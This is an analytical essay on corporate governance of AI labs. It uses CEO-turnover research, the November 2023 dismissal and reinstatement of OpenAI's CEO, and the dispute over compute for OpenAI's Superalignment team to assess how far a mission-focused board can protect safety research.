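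Official counts of firings probably understate the danger CEOs face, because many resign or retire before the board fires them. To avoid guessing who had really been fired, Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, took the departure rate among the best-performing companies as normal and attributed any excess at worse-performing companies to bad performance. By this measure, poor results caused between 38 and 55 per cent of all CEO departures, about twice the share that earlier studies had classified as forced. Even the rate of departures usually counted as voluntary was higher at poorly performing companies, at 13.7 per cent a year among the bottom twentieth of performers compared with 6.8 per cent among the top twentieth.

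This is good evidence that CEOs can lose their jobs without a formal dismissal, and it supports the deterrence reply. However, the boards in the study could easily see a breach. Jenter and Lewellen measured performance by a company's share price relative to its industry, which anyone can look up. Boards still reacted slowly, and results from the previous three or four years influenced their decisions. They acted on smaller declines when the company also faced a misconduct scandal, a campaign by activist investors or the departure of large shareholders. A mission body has no comparable measure of long-horizon safety research, and a lab can move processors several times before an ordinary board loses patience.

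A succession plan can make a CEO cheaper to replace. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, estimate that a plan cuts the financial cost of changing CEO by up to a third and makes the board's assessment of an internal successor 25 per cent more accurate. They studied American companies from 1998 to 2018, when boards fired about 3 per cent of CEOs a year. If a plan cut the whole of *C* by a third in the model above, from 4 to about 2.7, the threshold would rise from 4 to about 6.7 per cent.

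In Celentano and Mello's model, though, succession planning saves turnover costs only if the board promotes someone from inside, and an insider who has worked under the CEO for years may share the CEO's priorities. If a mission body chose an insider who would give 9 per cent over an outsider who would give 12, it would lose more than it saved. Boards that could benefit from planning also tend not to do it. Plans were in place in only about a third of the company-years in the sample. Celentano and Mello think that directors avoid the extra work and fear that the current CEO will take planning as a sign of distrust.

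### Choosing a CEO who shares the mission

A mission body can also avoid the need for threats by choosing the right CEO. In the model, a CEO who personally prefers 12 per cent gives 12 per cent without pressure. Replacing the original CEO with this one adds 10 points, while the threat adds 2. Such a CEO would also tend to pick sensible projects and settle unforeseen questions in the spirit of the mission, which a threshold on the total cannot achieve.

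This seems the best argument for the power to appoint, and it is largely right, but it depends on the CEO's preferences staying stable. Suppose that a well-chosen new CEO loses interest in safety research, or concludes after a rival's product launch that it can wait, and cuts its share from 12 to 6 per cent. The body has lost half of what it wanted, but it cannot use the threat of dismissal to reverse the cut because 6 per cent is still above the dismissal threshold of 4.

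Selection also requires a vacancy. At ordinary companies, vacancies are more common than the low rate of firings suggests. About 12 per cent of companies in Celentano and Mello's sample changed CEO each year, and roughly three in four of those vacancies arose without a firing. A board that waits can therefore choose a successor without having to fight the incumbent. But its next chance may be a decade away, too late to settle a disagreement about next quarter's compute.

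How much the choice of CEO changes research spending is a separate question, and economists disagree about the evidence. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar followed just over 500 top managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999 and spent at least three years at each. If research spending was unusually high at both companies under the same manager, the manager's personal style is probably a cause, while the companies' own habits explain the remaining differences in spending.

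The companies' habits explained most of the variation in research and development (R&D) spending. A statistical model with only the company, the year and a few financial measures accounted for 78 per cent of it. Adding the identity of the CEO raised this to 79 per cent, and adding finance chiefs and other top managers, many of them heads of divisions, raised it to 83 per cent. The other managers together therefore added more than the CEOs did, as one would expect if managers below the CEO hold much of the real authority over research.

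CEOs may still matter despite these figures, because companies differ so much in their normal research spending that little variation was left for any individual to explain. Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. A manager associated with an extra point of R&D spending at the first company was associated with about 0.65 of a point at the second. When Bertrand and Schoar treated managers as if they had arrived three years earlier, the relationship nearly disappeared, which suggests that spending changed after the manager came. This supports the idea that a board can learn a candidate's preferences from their record. But companies don't choose managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar say they were not estimating a causal effect.

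Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate the study and mostly got weaker results. They then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these made-up careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones did. The gain in explanatory power from adding managers may therefore come largely from the statistical method, so even the one point that Bertrand and Schoar credited to CEOs is uncertain.

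A better test uses companies that lost a CEO by chance. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared such departures with those that boards or CEOs had chosen. Small (2011), in *Managers Who Lack Style*, introduced an earlier version of the study. That version covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007 and counted deaths, illness and, in some parts, ordinary retirements as chance events. After chance departures, investment, debt and growth did not change unusually. After other departures, Fee and colleagues found unusually large changes in policy, which were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from.

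This pattern supports the selection reply. A new CEO does not automatically bring a new policy, but a board that wants one can apparently find a CEO to carry it out. A mission body with several good candidates could do the same. The shortage of candidates is a constraint in AI, because few people have run a frontier lab and some of them might decline to work under a board that had just fired their predecessor.

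New CEOs also reverse their predecessors' mistakes. *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions* (Weisbach, 1995) found that companies were more likely to sell a recently acquired business at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable, around a change of management. The increase was about the same whether the old CEO had resigned or had apparently retired at 65. A board may therefore be able to undo one large, visible decision by replacing the CEO or waiting for the CEO to retire. Denying processors to a safety team is harder to undo this way, because it may never have been a single decision.

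Firing a CEO may also delay investment. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2013) found that companies cut investment early in a CEO's tenure and raise it later. The gap between the first three years and the following ones was about as large as the effect of a business cycle, and it appeared both after firings and after departures unrelated to performance. *Corporate capital budgeting and CEO turnover* (Hornstein, 2013) found that many companies stopped investing around a change of CEO, though spending then rose sharply. If AI labs behave similarly, a mission body that fires a CEO to protect long-term research should expect the new CEO to review and postpone projects at first. The safety team might get a larger share of a smaller budget. The effect could be weaker at labs that have committed to buying compute years ahead, because they would find it harder to cut total spending.

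In theory, the choice of CEO may matter more at an AI lab than at most companies. *Managerial Style and Attention* (Dessein and Santos, 2021) models managers who divide limited attention among tasks. In complex settings, they concentrate on what they already know best, and small differences in expertise can lead to very different company behaviour. Because AI research is complex, a CEO with a background in safety research might notice and fund work that an equally well-meaning product specialist would overlook. Nobody has tested this prediction on AI labs.

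### How far the evidence applies to AI labs

The companies in these studies differ from AI labs in ways that could skew the results in either direction. Most are listed companies whose directors and CEO at least officially share a goal, and the board fires the CEO for failing to meet it. A mission body may want to fire a CEO who is doing very well by every commercial measure. Investors and employees who would welcome the removal of a poor manager have strong reasons to resist the removal of a successful one, so the usual estimates probably understate the cost of such a dismissal.

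Bertrand and Schoar's sample would also exclude a founder who has led one lab since its beginning. They could study only managers who had worked for at least two companies in their data, because they could not otherwise separate a manager's effect from the company's. Replacing a founder might change the allocation a good deal, since founders may have shaped their labs' research much more than a hired CEO could. Or the researchers they recruited might keep working on the same problems under anyone.

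The studies also measure broad totals, such as a company's investment or R&D spending, and none tracks how the company divides its research among projects. If a CEO kept the research budget constant and moved half of the safety team's processors to a new product, none of these totals would change.

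## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its CEO in November 2023?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. No other mission body has publicly tried to dismiss the CEO of a leading AI lab, so this episode is the best available evidence on two quantities in the model above, the cost of an attempt (*C*) and the chance that the dismissal lasts (*p*). It cannot show whether a dismissal redirects research, because the directors complained that Altman had not been honest with them, not that he had given too little to some line of research, and neither of his temporary successors stayed long enough to change a budget.

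Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In spring 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard former directors and executives describe the dismissal under oath. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Because the claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

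### The directors and their complaints

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a Georgetown University centre on security and emerging technology. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, described the board as small and inexperienced because better-known members such as Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had left. Although D'Angelo was independent, Quora was a large customer of OpenAI. A statement that 9to5Mac (2024) reprinted called it helpful to have a customer on the board.

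A majority of six is four. Altman and Brockman would hardly vote against Altman, so a dismissal needed Sutskever and all three independent directors.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board dismissed him. He said so in a sworn deposition in October 2025, and a LessWrong post, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, reproduces the released pages. He would not call it planning, because the idea was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors left in quick succession. The board had the legal right to dismiss its CEO throughout that year, but a director could not use that right without enough votes, and Altman presumably also knew how the board would vote.

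After the board's makeup had changed, the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three independent directors, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he told the jury that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board.

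Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. The memo included a story that Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had heard it from a colleague, and Sutskever never asked that colleague about it. He suggested several people the directors might interview, but did not know whether anyone had followed up. He said in 2025 that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

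Murati has confirmed some of it herself. She testified that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her most striking example, according to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), was that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, although she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as CEO.

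The former directors described a similar pattern. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported. Her concerns were his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018, spoke of repeated crises arising from Altman's behaviour and of executives who brought their own worries to the directors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had thought that the nonprofit structure could withstand pressure from investors, but only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, recalled that the board had been extremely concerned about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to it. (Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.)

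Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, telling the jury he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. When Musk's lawyer confronted him with the directors' accusations, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

Most of these complaints are about information. Without it, the board had formal authority but little real authority. By their own account, the directors dismissed the CEO to restore the trust that all their other powers depended on.

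### Whether safety was the reason

Accounts differ on whether the directors also acted out of concern for safety. When they announced the dismissal, a popular theory was that they thought Altman was commercialising the technology too fast. Fried and Reiter believe the directors acted at least partly because they thought OpenAI's safety mission demanded it.

According to MacLellan, OpenAI instead attributed the decision to a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board in a message to staff that weekend. The company said it was not a response to malfeasance or to its financial, business, safety or security practices.

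The law firm WilmerHale later reached much the same conclusion after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people, including the former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The firm also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons.

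One reason to read this summary carefully is that WilmerHale worked for a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Another is that OpenAI published only a summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the findings do not all favour Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Sutskever, who had little reason to defend the review, said under oath that he knew of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence, though he could not judge the investigation itself.

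The two accounts may be compatible. A director can object to false statements about a safety review without believing that the model was unsafe. Sutskever's memo included a complaint about the review of one model, GPT-4 Turbo, but he conceded in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. McCauley said that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Concern about safety seems to explain why the directors cared so much about the candour they accused Altman of lacking.

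Neither account lists the division of compute as a ground for dismissal, although OpenAI had publicly promised a safety team a share of it that summer. The memo comes closest to the research portfolio in two disputes over who would run research. In one, Altman had told Sutskever and a colleague called Jakub, presumably research director Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. In the other, Altman had neither accepted nor rejected a demand by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, to take charge of all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman's handling of both disputes but did not complain there about how many people or processors each line of research received.

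### From the vote to the return

In a video call on Friday 17 November, which Brockman, the chair, did not attend, the directors told Altman he was fired. In a statement that day, OpenAI (2023) named Murati interim CEO with immediate effect and announced a search for a permanent successor. According to Fortune (2023), the board said it dismissed Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with the directors, which hindered their ability to carry out their responsibilities. The board also removed Brockman as a director.

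The board had not consulted Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, or the other investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

The directors may also have hurried because they risked losing Toner's vote, though this is a guess. In October she had published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed her possible departure with Altman, and at one point supported her leaving. Without Toner, the majority against Altman would have shrunk from four to two to three to two, and a new director friendly to Altman could have tied the vote.

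Brockman resigned from the company the same Friday. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures within hours, including Pachocki's. If he is the Jakub in Sutskever's memo, one of the people Altman had supposedly misled was among the first to leave after the board dismissed Altman. McCauley and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them of an "evil coup".

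The executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalls that Toner replied, in blunter terms, that it would be consistent. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought the answer at that point was "definitely" no. So the four directors who had voted together disagreed about how much the company's survival mattered.

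Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, did not support the outcome either. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied that it was very bad. As interim CEO, she moved to rehire him.

Over the weekend, the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. This account comes from Sutskever, who took part in the call and described it from memory two years later. He did not know which side had contacted the other first. He was very unhappy with the idea, but recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at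 once. If his account is accurate, the directors were prepared to give a competitor control of the lab rather than return it to Altman.

On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with a second interim CEO, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. By Monday morning Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would join it, and employees were signing a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. About 700 of roughly 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever. He told the jury he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, and he has said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

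The board had needed Sutskever's vote on Friday, but it could have continued without him. With Altman and Brockman gone, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were a majority of the four remaining directors. But the next day, 21 November, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman formally resumed his post on 29 November. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on a three-member board with Bret Taylor, the new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

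Altman returned as CEO without a seat on the new board, which appointed a committee to oversee an outside review. In a December update to its post on his return, OpenAI (2023) said the committee had chosen WilmerHale after interviewing several law firms. In March 2024 the lawyers reported that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board then restored his seat and elected three more directors.

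### How people without a vote gained leverage

The directors gave way because the company could not run without people who were free to leave. Nobody overruled the directors, and WilmerHale did not question their right to dismiss the CEO.

**Employees** had the most direct leverage. A lab's knowledge of how to build its next model is largely in its employees' heads, and a board can't make them stay. The directors could also see, from a letter in which nine in ten employees threatened to leave, that a third interim CEO would fare no better than the first two. Nobody knows how many would have left. Signing was easy, and the signatories may have felt pressure from colleagues, but the threat was credible enough that they never had to carry it out.

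Many employees had a financial reason to sign. They held equity that would have lost much of its value if the company had collapsed, and press reports from that autumn described a plan to let staff sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission.

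Money was probably not the whole explanation. Sutskever testified that on the day after the vote he was not worried about losing his own equity. His lawyer would not let him say how much it was worth, but he confirmed that its value had risen since. Many employees may have trusted Altman, or resented a dismissal that the board would not explain. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the jury that he could not get clear answers from the directors either and considered the affair "amateur city", Courthouse News reported.

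Piedmont Exedra notes that the CEO was reinstated after Microsoft had announced jobs for all of OpenAI's staff. Employees who resign in protest normally go months without pay while they look for work. Microsoft's offer removed most of that hardship, which made the employees' threat to resign more credible. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, so it could offer researchers the machines they needed along with a salary.

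Nadella described the offer as a defensive move. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, he said he made it because employees were already planning to quit en masse. He also wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that a mass departure would have been bad for OpenAI and obviously bad for Microsoft, and reports that he tried to help Altman return to the leadership.

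In a hostile account of the same events, Musk alleges that Microsoft methodically entrenched itself in OpenAI and then helped to engineer a "coup" that seized the board. Altman's side used the same word for the dismissal. In both accounts, Microsoft wanted Altman back and acted on it. The evidence can be explained without a conspiracy, since Microsoft had $13 billion invested and customers who depended on OpenAI's models, which gave it ample reason to do what Nadella described. The motive makes little difference to a mission body, because either way an investor without a vote could make the board's decision unworkable within a weekend.

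Other investors, including Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, also pressed for Altman's return but had less leverage. They had some influence over who ran OpenAI because it needed far more money than it had, and they would supply the next round of funding. But losing future funding would have hurt the company more slowly than losing its staff, so these investors would probably have achieved little if the staff had accepted the new CEO.

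**Executives** mattered because the board needed someone to carry out its decisions, and it had chosen Murati. When she worked to bring Altman back instead, the directors had nobody inside the company to calm the staff or negotiate on the board's behalf, and had to hire Shear from outside.

### What the attempt cost

It helps to separate what the dismissal put at risk from what it turned out to cost, because the two are far apart.

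| | Put at risk | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Nearly all of its staff | Five days of disorder, two interim CEOs and a three-month legal review |
| Its investors | Most or all of their money | No lasting loss is apparent |
| The directors | Their seats and reputations | Three of the four who voted for dismissal lost their seats |
| The mission, as the directors saw it | The board's ability to hold the CEO to account | Altman returned, and most of the directors who distrusted him left |

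The company recovered quickly, and investors did very well afterwards. Ortutay and O'Brien gave its value as $852 billion in May 2026. Fried and Reiter say that the episode nearly wiped out OpenAI and its investors. The later success does not refute them, because investors escaped due to the dismissal's failure. If the directors had held out and most of the staff had left for Microsoft, OpenAI's other shareholders might have been left with very little, while Microsoft might have made up some of its loss by gaining those employees.

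WilmerHale found that the directors expected the dismissal to ease the company's internal management problems and did not anticipate that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever denied a newspaper's claim that he had expected the staff to cheer, and said he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". In the model's terms, the directors acted as if *C* were small and discovered within three days that it was very large.

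Later boards and CEOs know this. If directors at another lab now expect a dismissal to do more damage, they will tolerate more before firing a CEO, which gives the CEO more freedom over research. Some of the damage at OpenAI came from the board's haste and silence, though, so a board that prepared its case and chose a successor in advance might do less. How much less is uncertain, because employees would still have held equity and Microsoft would still have wanted to keep the team together.

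The episode is also evidence about *p*, but a single failure is not enough to estimate a probability. The legal conditions were about as favourable as a mission body could hope for, but Altman was popular with the staff, and his main investor could afford to hire all of them. A dismissal over an obvious crime, or of a CEO whom the employees disliked, would surely have had a better chance. A dismissal over a few percentage points of compute would probably have had a worse chance, since employees who would not accept a charge of dishonesty are unlikely to give up their equity over a compute allocation.

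Besides losing their seats, the directors faced interviews with WilmerHale's lawyers and then, two years later, questions under oath about how often they had attended meetings in person and what they had said in private. Earlier research on ordinary companies attributed much of boards' reluctance to fire CEOs to such personal discomfort. Anyone considering joining a mission body can now see an example of it.

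The damage to the mission is the hardest to assess, partly because the directors disagreed about it. If Toner believed, as Sutskever recalls, that destroying the company could serve the mission, she would have considered a mass resignation much less harmful than he did. A board of such directors could threaten a CEO very credibly. But the outcome was poor by her standard as well as his, since OpenAI survived under Altman and she lost her vote. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar whom MacLellan interviewed during the crisis, thought the board might have been right about Altman and still put its mission at risk by giving up control over the direction of AI.

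The new board did make a few improvements. It adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and created a committee on mission and strategy. A hotline might have helped the old directors, who had relied heavily on one executive's screenshots. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. The three who joined in March 2024 had led or advised the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery-delivery company Instacart, and OpenAI cited their experience with large organisations and complex regulation.

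Fried and Reiter also point out that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left, some to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI, and they count this longer-term loss as part of the directors' failure. The timing fits in Sutskever's case, since he left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, but he testified that he had "a big new vision" which suited a new company better. Others may have left over a dispute about resources for safety research after Altman's return, rather than over the vote of 17 November.

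## Who decides how much computing power safety research gets?

The best-documented dispute over resources for safety research at OpenAI concerned its Superalignment team, which the company created four months before the board dismissed Altman and disbanded six months after he returned. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, an unusually pure example of long-term safety research. Most of what outsiders know about the team's computing power comes from about half a dozen people who spoke anonymously to Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, so the evidence is weaker than the sworn testimony about the dismissal.

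### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Jan Leike, the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent), and Ilya Sutskever, then a member of the nonprofit board. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then running it on vast amounts of compute. The team would need compute well before it had such a system, because it also planned to train misaligned models on purpose and check whether its methods caught them.

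OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligent AI. Leike posted that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later examined the promise in a New Yorker investigation of Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised that April. In passages that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, they report that Altman had talked of endowing a prize but in the spring of 2023 began to argue for an in-house team instead. They put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool". It could help OpenAI keep safety researchers from the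 day the company made it, while the cost would be spread over the next four years.

### What 20 per cent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20 per cent. The figure might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

An example shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the promise and its capacity tripled every year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. (The tripling is an assumption to make the arithmetic easy.)

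| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever the company has | 20 units (20%) | 60 units (20%) | 180 units (20%) | 540 units (20%) | 800 units |
| A fixed 20 units every year | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (6.7%) | 20 units (2.2%) | 20 units (0.7%) | 80 units |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5 units (5%) | 5 units (1.7%) | 5 units (0.6%) | 5 units (0.2%) | 20 units |
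| 20 units in all, mostly at the end | 1 unit (1%) | 1 unit (0.3%) | 1 unit (0.1%) | 17 units (0.6%) | 20 units |

The promise is forty times as large under the most generous reading as under the least generous. The words "to date" seem to rule out the most generous reading, but the South China Morning Post left them out and wrote of a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a fifth of all its compute for that period. "Secured" is ambiguous too. If it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, and the company had already ordered most of what it would use until 2027, the promise would come close to the top row. OpenAI did not disclose in the announcement how much compute it had secured.

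Even on the fixed reading, managers could keep the promise and still give this research less than 1 per cent of the company's compute by the fourth year. On the last reading, they would have to provide almost nothing for three years, and nobody could show before July 2027 that they had broken the promise. A director who wanted to enforce it would first have had to get the managers to agree on what it meant.

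### How OpenAI shared out its processors

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, describes two ways for an OpenAI research team to get compute. The main one was the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models.

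By Kahn's account, OpenAI gave the Superalignment team a budget far below the promised share of computing power, and leaders routinely turned down its flex requests even though its total never came close to 20 per cent. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, usually gave the team the bad news, and Mira Murati and others helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

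The flex refusals may have hurt more than the small budget. Researchers cannot know which experiment will work, and a promising result usually calls for a larger test straight away. A team that cannot get flex compute has to wait for the next quarterly budget and then compete with other teams' plans. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one.

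Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it actually got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster of machines, with the worst chips. If those chips did half as much work as the company's average chip, 2 per cent of the chips would provide only about 1 per cent of the computing power. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

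In the example above, 1 or 2 per cent would be 1 or 2 units in the first year. That is well short of the 5 units an even spread would require, but enough if most of the compute were left until the end. So the reported figure doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, but it does show that the team got much less than its members had expected.

Leike is the only one of these witnesses who complained of the shortage under his own name. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity. They had good reason to ask, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back equity from people who criticised it. The New Yorker's four people may include some of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

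All of these people also saw the budget from the losing team's side. Nobody has published how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other research teams. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reports that Brockman said in a company video that demand for products such as image generation makes it hard to invest in research at all. If every research team was short of processors, the refusals look less like a judgement on safety. But a promise of a fixed share matters most when processors are scarce, so a general shortage is a poor excuse for not keeping it.

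### Whether the failed dismissal made things worse

When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Five of Kahn's sources agreed, and said access had become worse after the board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Another source disputed this and said the problem had been there from the start.

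Both accounts could be true, since a small allocation can shrink further. They have different implications for mission bodies, however.

Suppose the shortage began in the summer of 2023. The nonprofit board still had the legal right to move processors then, but the team did not get the ones it was due. Sutskever, who presumably knew how much his team was getting, could have asked the board to step in, but no published account says that he did. He may have expected the next quarterly budget to fix the shortage, or thought it hopeless to raise the matter with a board that had more basic doubts about its CEO.

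If access got worse only after November, the failed dismissal may have harmed the research that safety-minded directors would most have wanted to protect. Kahn's sources think Sutskever's absence mattered. He never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and they said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. Resentment among managers or rising demand from ChatGPT's customers could also explain the change. The published evidence cannot separate these causes, and it does not show that Altman ordered a cut.

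If Kahn's sources are right, the directors chose as interim CEO one of the executives who were turning down the safety team's requests, Murati. Even if the dismissal had succeeded, *r*, the share that a successor would give in the earlier model, might have been no higher than Altman's. Perhaps Murati was only applying his priorities and would have chosen differently as CEO, but her remark that the 20 per cent had never been realistic makes this doubtful.

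### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

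Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post on social media. They wrote that the company would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways of making future, more powerful models safe. The public learned from this post that OpenAI was moving its research portfolio away from the long-horizon work it had called critical to its mission ten months earlier.

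The reorganisation might help safety research. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether the researchers might do better inside OpenAI's broader research arm than in a separate team, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. A safety researcher who works alongside the people training the next model can use that project's processors without having to win a separate budget. But nobody outside the project can then tell how much of its compute goes to safety.

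Safety research needed people as much as computing power. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned from OpenAI that April, estimated that about 30 of its staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left by August. He did not think they had coordinated. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said. He also said that some former Superalignment researchers had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so some of the research continued after the team ended. His count is one critic's estimate. OpenAI did not offer a different one, and a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record.

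If Kokotajlo is roughly right, the company lost nearly half of its researchers in this field within months without any manager having to decide this. A mission body that watched only the budget would have missed the loss. It would also have found it hard to reverse, because a board cannot order people to come back the way it can order a larger allocation of processors.

### What OpenAI later said it had promised

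On 22 July 2024, five senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate, 2024). If so, they asked him to describe the steps it was taking. They asked for the percentage that safety research actually received only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without disclosing it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). In a post that NDTV reproduced, Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company".

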